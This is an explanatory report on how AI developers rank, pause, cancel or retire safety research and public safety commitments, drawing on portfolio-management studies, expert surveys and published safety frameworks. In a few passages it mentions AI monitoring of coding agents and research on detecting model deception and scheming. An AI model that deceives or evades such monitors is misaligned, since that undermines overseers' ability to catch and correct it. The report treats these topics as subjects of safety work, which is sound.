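# How AI developers prioritise, pause or cancel safety research and commitments

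## What developers decide when they continue or stop safety work

AI developers are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models and offer them to the public or to businesses. Most of the big ones also fund safety work, which includes research, tests and protective measures meant to prevent serious harm from misuse or from unintended model behaviour. No developer has enough researchers, computing power or time to do all of this work, so managers decide which parts to continue, postpone or drop. Occasionally they also withdraw a safety promise that the company made in public.

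### The developers and their safety work

Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic (Claude); OpenAI (ChatGPT); Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. No other developer got above a D+. This is probably why the best-documented cases of stopped safety work come from those three companies.

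Safety work falls roughly into five kinds. Alignment research tries to make a model reliably do what its makers intend. OpenAI, for example, has trained AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model instead of judging it by its answers alone. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public page of dated safety goals, all the company's recent model reports include interpretability evidence. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could help someone do great damage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the example of Anthropic's trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons.

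Misuse safeguards are added around a finished model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes them as layers of defence that operate while people use the model, including classifiers (small filter models), monitors and rapid-response protocols. A typical example is a filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen. Security protects the model from theft and sabotage. OpenAI, for example, pays outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities in its systems.

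### Projects and commitments

Ending a research project and dropping a commitment are different acts, though news coverage often treats them as the same. A project occupies researchers and chips that other teams want. A commitment is a public statement that the developer will do something, which limits its later choices. In the version of Meta's safety framework that METR compared in December 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Such a promise hardly restricts a developer while all its models stay below the threshold, but it may force the developer to give up a product once a model crosses it.

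Safety research projects are always at risk of losing out to other projects, whereas a safety commitment can go unchallenged for years and then come under heavy pressure within a week, usually from people trying to meet a launch date.

Some safety work is no longer research but still uses computing power every day. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a system, built on one of its strongest reasoning models, that reads their whole conversation history and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Switching this system off would immediately free the chips and remove the protection.

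Commitments also depend on projects. A company that promises to test every model for dangerous abilities needs people to run the tests. If managers move those people to other work, the published promise stays the same, so readers of the policy cannot see the change. A developer can also withdraw a promise while keeping the research behind it fully staffed.

A developer promises to keep a commitment but only hopes to reach a goal. The distinction matters because companies make it deliberately. Anthropic describes the items on its roadmap as goals and warns that they may change. Missing a roadmap date therefore doesn't break a promise, whereas releasing an untested model would if the company had promised to test it.

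### Portfolios, gates, roadmaps and frameworks

Companies in other industries have faced the same problem of too many projects for decades, and some of the vocabulary comes from them. *Portfolio Management in New Product Development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1997) defines portfolio management as a dynamic process in which a business keeps revising its list of active projects. Managers assess and rank new projects, may accelerate, kill or deprioritise existing ones, and shift resources accordingly. A project that deserved its funding in January may not deserve it in June, even if the team has done everything right, because a better project has appeared or chips have run short. Cooper and colleagues also point out that projects at very different stages compete for the same resources, so managers have to compare projects they know a lot about with others they can only guess at.

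A developer's safety portfolio is all the safety research, safeguards and promises it is funding at one time. A developer may not keep all of this on one list. OpenAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that its technical safety teams work under two heads, one for safety systems and one for alignment.

A gate is a scheduled review at which managers are meant to continue, hold or stop a project. Gates are partly a guard against escalation of commitment, the habit of continuing to invest in a project after the evidence has turned against it. "Commitment" here is psychological and doesn't refer to public promises. Stage-Gate's *Portfolio Management*, a page from a firm that sells a method of this kind, distinguishes companies that rely mainly on gates from those that rely mainly on reviews of the whole portfolio. Managers assess one project at a gate but compare all projects at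 a portfolio review, so a safety project could pass every gate on its merits and still lose its computing chips at the portfolio review. Some firms compare projects with a scoring model, which rates each project on several criteria, weights the ratings and adds them into one number for ranking.

A roadmap is a dated list of goals an organisation says it intends to reach. Anthropic's is public, but companies keep most planning documents of this type internal.

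A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and several developers have since replaced theirs. Frameworks commonly set thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger security and safeguards once a model reaches them. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The law doesn't fix how strict the framework must be, since developers still describe their own approach and thresholds.

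### What can happen to a piece of safety work

"Stopped" covers too many different events to be of much use. Take an invented case. A developer employs five researchers to build a lie detector for its models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when an answer contradicts information the model holds. The team has a block of chips, a target date in June and a gate every three months. The detector might meet any of these ends, or go on without one:

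| Outcome | What happens to the lie detector |
|---|---|
| Continued | The team keeps its people and chips, and the June date stands. |
| Postponed | Managers move the target date to December. The goal stays the same. |
| Deprioritised | Three researchers and half the chips go to another team. Nobody formally ends the project. |
| Paused | Work stops, and managers say that it will resume, ideally under a stated condition such as the delivery of new chips. |
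| Retired | The developer removes the detector from its roadmap without declaring the goal fully met. |
| Completed | The detector passes the test that the team set at the start, and the developer declares the goal met. |
| Cancelled | Managers decide that the work is over, tell the team and reassign everyone. |
| Nominally alive | The detector is still on the roadmap and still has a leader, but nobody has the time or the chips to work on it. |

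Several of these decisions overlap. A deprioritised project can lose researchers one at a time until it exists only in name, without anyone having decided on that outcome. A pause with no condition for restarting can have the same result. Postponing work is often harmless, but a third delay gives an observer more reason than the first to doubt that the work will be done.

Unlike the other decisions, retirement applies to a goal, so the research can continue afterwards. For example, managers may retire a June target for a lie detector because they think the work is worthwhile but the target was badly worded, or because they want to cancel the work quietly. Outsiders can't tell which on the day the goal is retired. Completion is also open to misuse, because it depends on a test that somebody wrote down beforehand. If the original goal was only to "make progress on detecting deception", the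 developer can declare it complete whenever it likes.

These distinctions matter in practice mainly because they affect reversibility, meaning how quickly and cheaply a developer can restore stopped work or a withdrawn promise. If the lie-detector team is paused, with its code in order and its five members still employed there, it could be running again within days. After a cancellation, the researchers may have left for a competitor, and even with money the developer couldn't quickly replace what they knew about why the first two versions failed. A developer can restore the wording of a promise in an afternoon, but getting people to believe it again takes longer.

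### What outsiders can see

Policies, roadmaps, research papers and the reports that accompany new models are first-hand evidence of what a developer chose to publish. Almost everything that happened before publication is private. The public mostly relies on journalists and former staff to learn, if at all, how projects were ranked, how many chips each team got and what managers said when reviewing whether a project should continue.

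Even in the documents they publish, developers deliberately leave some information out. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to keep attackers from learning about its defences, but shows the full text to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Under its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasons for releasing a major model but may redact or summarise test results and safeguards. It keeps internal records of the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, and employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. Regulators may see more than the public does. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish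 public documents from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require, and they argue that models used only inside a company currently get limited outside oversight.

Figures for staff and money are worse. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical people worked on safety. Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number. Outside estimates are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts Google DeepMind at 30 people and OpenAI at 15. OpenAI's survey answer in 2026 lists eight safety subteams and projects, so 15 looks low unless the count used a very narrow definition of safety research or the teams grew a lot in between. With estimates this uncertain, an outsider could easily miss the loss of a whole team.

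Computing power is no easier to trace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the major gaps in company disclosure, in a year when the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of how much AI companies reveal, fell from 58 to 40. A newer kind of source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) used the filing to report $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, but that total doesn't show how much of the computing went to safety. The newspaper also found in the filing that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Such a statement deserves more trust than a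 blog post because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued.

Journalists and former employees can reveal what no company would publish. In late October 2026, the Wall Street Journal covered OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #192*. Such accounts are a skewed sample because people talk to reporters when they are angry or alarmed. A project that ended without upsetting anyone goes unreported, and a researcher who lost access to computing chips may sincerely misjudge why.

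Research papers also give a skewed picture of what companies fund, because companies have good reasons not to publish some work, particularly on security. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies' influence on published safety research, up to March 2025, was strongest in model alignment and in testing and evaluation, and that most of this research concerned models before release.

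Outsiders may gain more access to AI companies. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. It is unclear whether these evaluators or monitors could tell the public anything about research priorities.

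Outsiders can often establish when a company changed a public goal or promise. It is harder to establish why, because the only account usually comes from the company itself. Comparing companies is harder still. If a developer publishes twenty goals and drops three, critics can point to those three, but they have no such examples for a developer that publishes none, whatever it has cancelled. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers, admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to take official reports as truthful. There are other reasons to treat its grades with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and Mistral complained to Axios that the grading method penalises companies that release their models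 openly.

Silence is the hardest thing to interpret. If the hypothetical lie-detector team publishes no paper for a year, it may be working at full capacity on something too sensitive to publish, two members may be continuing the work one day a week, or the team may have been disbanded months earlier.

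## How scored rankings order a research portfolio

When managers have twenty proposals and money for eight, they can score each proposal and fund the highest-scoring ones. AI developers reveal little about whether they do this, so the fullest descriptions of the methods come from makers of chemicals, minerals and telephone equipment. Cooper and colleagues gathered data from 35 firms in the 1990s, five of them through long interviews, and described how managers ranked their projects. They chose firms with experience of managing portfolios, so their examples probably show more careful practice than was typical.

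### Expected commercial value

English China Clay, a minerals producer, used a formula called expected commercial value, or ECV:

ECV = (NPV × SI × Pcs − C) × Pts − D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NPV | Net present value: the project's forecast future earnings, converted into today's money |
| SI | Strategic importance, which managers score as 1, 2 or 3 |
| Pcs | Probability of commercial success, assuming that the product works |
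| C | Cost of launching the product, including new plant and equipment |
| Pts | Probability of technical success |
| D | Development cost still to come |

The formula is a small decision tree. The company pays D whether or not the product works. The product works with probability Pts, and if it does, the company pays C to launch it and has a chance Pcs of earning the NPV, which managers scale up if the project matters to their strategy. The formula excludes money already spent because no decision can recover it.

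Suppose a project has an NPV of $40 million, an SI of 2, a Pcs of 0.5, a launch cost (C) of $5 million, a Pts of 0.8 and a development cost (D) of $5 million. Multiplying the NPV by 2 and then by 0.5 gives $40 million. Subtracting the launch cost leaves $35 million, multiplying by 0.8 gives $28 million, and subtracting the development cost gives an ECV of $23 million. A cruder method would multiply the earnings by both probabilities and subtract all the costs, which gives $22 million. The results differ by $1 million because the cruder method always subtracts the $5 million launch cost, which the company avoids in the one case in five where the technology fails.

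Halving both probabilities, to 0.25 and 0.4, and changing nothing else reduces the ECV from 23 to 1. Early in a project, hardly anyone can say with confidence whether the chance of commercial success is a half or a quarter, so two uncertain estimates can decide whether the project ranks near the top of the list or near the bottom. With the original probabilities, raising the strategic score (SI) from 1 to 3 raises the ECV from 7 to 39, so a manager who already favours a project can improve its ranking by giving it a higher score.

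One executive told Cooper and colleagues that multiplying two very uncertain probabilities would always be unfair to the more venturesome projects. He had a point, because people find it easier to assign a low probability to an unfamiliar idea than to defend a very high estimate of what it might earn. But the arithmetic itself is not biased against risk, since a project that is unlikely to succeed can still rank first if its payoff is large enough.

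### Value per unit of the scarce resource

English China Clay ranked its projects by expected commercial value (ECV) divided by the capital each project needed, because it was short of capital. A company short of researchers might divide by researcher-months instead, and an AI developer short of computing time could divide by that.

The division can change the whole list. Take a budget of 10 and four projects:

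| Project | Score | Cost | Score per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | 10.0 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 20.0 |
| C | 55 | 3 | 18.3 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |

Managers with a budget of 10 who rank projects by score fund A first, because it has the highest score. A costs 8, which leaves too little for any other project, so they end up with 80 points. If they rank by score per unit of cost, they fund B, C and D instead of A, spend the whole budget and get 165 points.

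Cooper and colleagues tried this rule on random sets of projects and found it worked very well. It can still go wrong when managers can't fund part of a project. With the same budget of 10, a project that scores 30 and costs 1 ranks above a project that scores 100 and costs 10. Funding the small project leaves 9, so the large one no longer fits. With only a few big projects on the list, comparing whole combinations is safer.

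*Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (Cooper and Sommer, 2023) describes a real portfolio review at a company whose name is disguised. The company's six approved projects needed a total of $2.6 million a quarter, but it had only $1.5 million and had been running all six at roughly half speed. Managers ranked the projects by NPV per dollar of development cost and by a scorecard, and had enough money for the top four. They put the other two on hold, including a drilling fluid with the largest NPV, $5.8 million, because it alone would have taken $1 million a quarter.

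This assumes that scores can be added, so that a project worth 60 and a project worth 55 are together worth 115. That may be badly wrong for safety research, though it is roughly true for products that sell to different customers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques by how each could fail, and concludes that many of them plausibly share failure modes. If B, C and D were three monitoring tools that all missed the same kind of deception, funding all three would achieve little more than funding the best of them, and A might have been the better choice.

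### Averaging ranks

A telecommunications hardware supplier, which Cooper and colleagues call Company G, wanted to rank on several measures without building a complicated model. Its managers multiplied each project's rate of return and NPV by the probability of technical success, and scored strategic importance from 1 to 5. They then ranked the projects on each measure separately and averaged the three ranks. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the method with six projects (ranks in brackets):

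| Project | Adjusted rate of return | Adjusted NPV | Strategic importance | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 16.0 (2) | 8.0 (2) | 5 (1) | 1.67 |
| Epsilon | 10.8 (4) | 18.0 (1) | 4 (2) | 2.33 |
| Delta | 11.1 (3) | 7.8 (3) | 2 (4) | 3.33 |
| Omega | 18.7 (1) | 5.1 (4) | 1 (6) | 3.67 |
| Gamma | 9.0 (6) | 4.5 (5) | 3 (3) | 4.67 |
| Beta | 10.5 (5) | 1.4 (6) | 2 (4) | 5.00 |

Ranking is attractive because anyone can do it on a sheet of paper, and nobody has to decide how many dollars a point of strategic importance is worth. But ranks don't show how far apart the projects are. Epsilon's adjusted NPV is more than twice Alpha's, yet Epsilon ranks only one place higher, the same lead that Alpha has over Delta with an NPV that is barely larger.

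A stranger flaw is that removing projects from the list can change how the remaining ones compare. Delta is ahead of Omega in the table. If managers cancel Gamma and Beta, the two worst projects, and rank the remaining four again, Delta and Omega tie with a mean rank of 3, although nothing about either has changed. Omega came last on strategic importance partly because Gamma and Beta ranked above it. A team whose project sits near the funding line could therefore gain or lose funding depending on whether proposals that were never serious competitors stay on the list.

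### Hoechst's scoring model

The American arm of Hoechst, a chemical company, spent several years refining a scoring model that Cooper and colleagues considered one of the best they had seen. Managers answered 19 questions about each project on a scale from 1 to 10. Written descriptions fixed the meaning of 1, 4, 7 and 10, so that two managers who both gave a 7 were more likely to mean the same thing. The questions fell under five factors:

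| Factor | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | How many years until the project pays back its costs? |
| Fit with business strategy | 2 | How well does the project suit the strategy for its product line? |
| Strategic leverage | 4 | Does the project open up new technical and commercial fields? |
| Probability of commercial success | 6 | How intense is the competition? |
| Probability of technical success | 4 | How large is the technical gap? |

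Managers added up the answers within each factor, multiplied each total by a weight and added the results. A project had to reach 50% of the maximum score at a gate, and the company then compared it with the projects it was already funding. The weights matter because some factors had more questions than others. The chance of commercial success had six questions, worth up to 60 points, while fit with strategy had two, worth up to 20, so with equal weights commercial success would count three times as much.

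The 50% cut-off was also lower than it sounds. The middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so a project that managers rated at the midpoint on all 19 questions would get 55% of the maximum and pass, whatever the weights. Hoechst could still reject such a project because the score was only one input to its decision. A developer that copied the cut-off and relied on the score alone would reject very few projects.

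Managers at these firms were generally pleased with scoring models but named several faults. One Hoechst executive said the scores gave false precision, like measuring a soft banana with a micrometer. The Royal Bank of Canada cut its long list of criteria to five because projects that scored well on one criterion tended to score well on most of the others (a halo effect), so the extra criteria added little information. At another firm, large projects kept ranking highest because the model didn't divide scores by cost.

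None of the ranking methods shows whether the chosen projects make sense together. The top eight could all be short-term, or all depend on the same technology. Some firms therefore plotted each project's reward against its chance of success. One chemical company found that it was spending more than half its money on easy projects with small rewards, and about a quarter on projects that were unlikely to succeed and would earn little if they did. But most managers did not know what the right balance would be. Cooper and Sommer suggest dividing the budget by type of project first and ranking only within each type, which at least stops many small improvements from crowding out everything else.

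### How well the methods perform

The best evidence on how well these methods work comes from surveys by Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt. *Portfolio management for new product development* (2001) compared methods across a large sample of North American firms on six measures of performance. Financial methods were the most popular and gave the worst results overall. The top-performing firms relied more on scoring models and on strategic methods, in which the company's strategy guides how it divides the money. Their earlier study of 205 US companies, *New product portfolio management* (1999), reached much the same conclusion. It also found that the best performers tended to use more than one method and to apply their procedure to every project.

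These are correlations, and a well-run firm may have both a good scoring model and good projects without the model having produced the projects. The researchers also worked as consultants to companies on this kind of problem. Still, it is plausible that financial methods do badly because their main input is a poor forecast, which an elaborate formula does little to fix. Cooper and Sommer give the example of Procter & Gamble, a company with a good record in new products, whose NPV forecasts averaged less than half of what the products went on to earn.

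Scoring models also depend on guesses, but they spread the risk over several. They may also help by getting managers to discuss their disagreements. In the meetings that Cooper and Sommer recommend, senior managers score a project independently, see everyone's scores on a screen, and ask whoever gave the highest and lowest to explain why. Users told Cooper and Sommer that this discussion was more useful than the final score.

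This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety, since most safety research has no revenue forecast and would need something like a scorecard anyway. But commercial scorecards are based on decades of studies of which products succeeded. Cooper and Sommer cite models that predicted outcomes before development with up to 83% accuracy. Nobody can check a safety scorecard this way, because the disasters that projects are meant to prevent are likely to be rare, and when none happens it is hard to tell which project prevented one.

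### Scoring without revenue

The usual substitute for revenue comes from charity. Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out where money does the most good, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. In the stricter version these are three ratios that multiply together:

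Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent 1,000 units of harm, that doubling current spending would solve 5% of it, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. Another $1 million is a 10% increase, so it solves about 0.5% of the problem and prevents about 5 units of harm. If the world already spent $100 million a year, the same $1 million would prevent only about half a unit. This is why extra money can do more good on a slightly less important problem that hardly anyone works on.

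In practice people seldom have these quantities, so they rate each criterion from 1 to 5 and multiply or add the ratings. This loses much of the logic, because a problem rated 5 for importance could be a thousand times worse than one rated 4, and the scale can't show that difference.

A developer using these criteria would also have to decide what counts as neglected. University researchers may be studying a problem intensively, but if they lack access to the company's unreleased models, the work that requires those models remains undone. Scoring the cost of research is also difficult, because some safety methods make the finished model slower, more expensive or less capable, a burden researchers call a safety tax. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* finds the fewest failure modes in two approaches with a high safety tax, and predicts that private developers will avoid this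 tax for fear of falling behind. A score based on the research alone would miss the tax, because it applies only if the research succeeds and a developer uses the resulting method.

### What experts say when asked for scores

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and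 colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They did not rate neglectedness.

Some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
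| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, manipulates people or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automated tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
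| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |

The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of the three raters had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and ask readers not to treat them as ground truth, which seems right. The fourth and sixth places look more reliable because more people rated those areas and largely agreed.

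The definition of tractability strongly affected the ranking. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, was rated among the most important areas in the survey but came 44th, partly because raters doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Large developers can spend far more than that and already own the systems that need protecting, so the ranking is a poor guide to whether they should work on access control. Multiplying the ratings also lowers the rank of areas whose importance and tractability ratings are far apart. Access control and uncertainty quantification (measuring how sure a model is of its answers) both have ratings that add up to 7.5, but uncertainty quantification comes 35th because both its ratings are 3.75.

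*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* found the fewest failure modes in two approaches, one of which is iterated distillation and amplification, the bottom row of the table. This approach trains a model to imitate what a person can do with the help of earlier versions of the model, and then repeats the process. The survey's raters agreed that it was important but were lukewarm about the chances of making progress on it cheaply. Even if both judgements are correct, a manager would still have to decide whether to prioritise it.

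An average score can also hide disagreement. The twelve people who rated verifiable and robust architectures disagreed more than the raters of any other area. The variance of their scores was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, and the maximum possible on a 1-to-5 scale is about 4. Some must have thought the area close to essential and others close to worthless, so its middling average matches almost nobody's opinion. Raters agreed most about hidden abilities, where the variances were 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability.

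Some of this disagreement may be about the goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that researchers use "alignment" for several different aims, and that a realistic project could advance one of them while setting back another. If they are right, one expert may rate a project 5 and another rate it 1 because they have different aims in mind, and averaging their scores would wrongly make the project look moderately important. A developer would do better to decide which aim it is pursuing before averaging the scores.

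Some areas also dropped out of the ranking for reasons unrelated to their merit. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings, including everything under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Within about a year, a much larger group of experts had listed measures of that automation among its priorities.

Funding a ranked list from the top can also unbalance a portfolio. Nine of the survey's top fifteen areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, so a developer that funded them in order would become very good at noticing dangerous behaviour but might have few ways to prevent it. The commercial firms made the same complaint thirty years earlier. Dividing the budget by type of work before ranking would help here too.

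### When cost and neglect enter the score

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came closer to using all three criteria, though only for AI security. They began with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for substantial existing work. The team combined these results into a cost-effectiveness score.

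The top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness have only two entries in common: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Managers who fund work by importance will therefore choose mostly different projects from those who fund by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems came first for importance but missed the cost-effectiveness top ten. A public hub of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness because it is fairly easy to build, though it missed the top ten for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by one of the organisations involved, notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

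This ranking also warrants caution. Irregular, whose staff helped design the study, sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and specifications for top-tier security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. This is a conflict of interest, even though Gekker and colleagues disclose it at length and had independent reviewers look for bias in the method. The search for existing work also covered only public sources, so an area could look neglected when several companies were already working on it privately.

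Ranking risks by severity doesn't settle which research to do first either. MIT Sloan reports on a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds to clarify where they agree and disagree. The five risks they ranked as most severe included competitive pressures and concentrated power. A safety team can't do much about either with a research project, however high they rank.

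### Priorities without numbers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It lists urgent research for seven areas of policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control, without scoring or ranking the research within each area. This probably made agreement easier, because contributors could all accept biological misuse and the oversight of AI agents as priorities without saying whether to take computing time from one for the other.

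Casper and colleagues also write in the document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For image-based abuse, for instance, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A developer in that position might prevent more harm by installing a safeguard that already works than by funding the highest-scoring new project, but a list of only research projects doesn't let it compare the two.

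No developer seems to have published scores for its own safety projects, although some may well keep them internally. Readers can see from Anthropic's published goals what the company chose, but not which proposals narrowly missed selection, by how much, or whether anyone scored them.

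## Why scored rankings often fail to stop projects

A ranking shows managers which project is the weakest, but that project often continues anyway. To end it, somebody has to tell the team, move its people to other work and answer for the decision if the project later looks like a missed opportunity.

Cooper and colleagues describe a large consumer firm that audited 60 of its current projects. Reviews slowed about 53 of them (88%), but managers seriously considered ending only the other seven or so. People at some firms complained that cancelled projects came back, sometimes under a new name. One frustrated manager said that ten projects entered the company's process, all ten reached launch and one succeeded.

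Some of these firms had no working method for ranking projects, and one might have helped them. At one company, managers plotted their projects by risk and reward, saw that half were in the wrong part of the chart, and had cut the list in half by the end of the year. The harder problem is a project that keeps its funding after everyone has seen its poor score.

In 1970 the electronics company RCA built its first prototype of SelectaVision, a player for video discs the size of an LP record. Some experts already thought the technology obsolete, according to Royer in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*. By 1977 all RCA's competitors had given up videodisc research, but RCA kept paying for it. The player became one of the biggest flops in the history of consumer electronics.

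An audit can't show how many of the 53 express trains the firm should have stopped, because a flop is easier to recognise afterwards. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the case and know which choice is better. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior managers what to do about a new product that was failing after its launch. Between 45% and 100% of them kept it going, depending on the version of the experiment. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial figures chose to stop. The managers showed escalation of commitment, and researchers disagree about its causes.

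### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Companies usually approve a project based on a business case, which forecasts the project's costs and earnings. In *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020), Klingebiel and Esser studied how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its innovation projects. Its series of gates was supposed to keep the initial commitment small. Projects escalated anyway, and Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in data from a second company.

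In the early stages, the forecasts were too uncertain for anyone to refute. Suppose a team predicts that its phone will sell two million units in three years' time. A sceptic at the first gate may suspect that half a million is more realistic but has no more evidence than the team, so the project passes. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping*, a study of the managers who decide at gates, also suggests that escalation probably begins this early, when it is hard to tell a fruitless project from a promising one.

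By the time better evidence became available, people were concentrating on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. A scoring model can't correct for this. If nobody replaces the forecast of two million, the project keeps its old rank, and managers at the next meeting compare projects using figures that may be a year out of date.

When somebody did revise a business case downwards, Klingebiel and Esser found that the bad news brought the project more attention within the company, and this attention appeared to make stopping it less likely. *Past the Tipping Point* (2001), an article about constant crisis work in product development, describes how such attention can rescue a project. A few months before its planned launch, a product called Project X turned out to have serious design flaws. Postponing it would have disrupted other products whose designs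 had to fit around it. Developers worked almost non-stop for months and carried parts to the testing stations by hand, while senior managers reviewed their progress every week.

The rescue may have been the right decision, because a score for Project X alone would leave out the damage to the products that depended on it. But it took many working hours, some of which might otherwise have gone to projects with better prospects.

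According to *Research* (2021), a newsletter's summary of an article by Klingebiel, companies are tempted to fudge gate requirements for struggling projects, especially requirements that concern future users. Managers find this kind of bad news easier to ignore than a technical fault, which everyone can see, because the customers who may not want the product are still hypothetical. In this summary, Klingebiel advises against looking for proof of failure, because there will never be any.

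The wish to finish also appears in experiments. Boehne and Paese discuss earlier experiments in which people were much more willing to keep investing when a project was close to completion, while the amount already spent made virtually no difference. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, which combines 20 experiments, finds instead that past spending has a large effect, and a stronger one for information technology projects than for others. The effects of past spending and closeness to completion are hard to separate in real companies, where people may well assume that a project that has used 90% of its budget is about 90% complete.

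Finishing a project that will lose money overall can be the right decision. Suppose a project costs $12 million in total and will earn $10 million. The company should not have started it, but once it has spent $9 million, another $3 million will bring in $10 million, so it should continue. Expected commercial value ignores money already spent, so it would correctly rank this project higher near the end than at the beginning. An outsider who saw only that the company kept funding a project that lost $2 million overall might wrongly call it escalation.

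One remedy for forecasts that nobody updates is to agree in advance on the result that would end the project. Boulding and colleagues tested two versions of this remedy. Asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch did little to reduce the bias, and some later ignored their rule, perhaps because they felt entitled to change what they had written. Committing managers to a ready-made rule worked much better, although it didn't remove the bias completely.

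A rule set in advance also helps anyone who doubts the forecast of two million sales. They only have to get everyone to agree, before any results arrive, that fewer than 200,000 advance orders by March will end the project, rather than win an argument about the distant future.

### How managers reinterpret bad news

People can interpret even a clear result in different ways. Older theories of escalation mostly blamed personal involvement, since a manager who approved a project loses face by ending it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) compared this with another possibility, that anyone who once thought well of a project reads later evidence about it too favourably, whether or not they were responsible for it.

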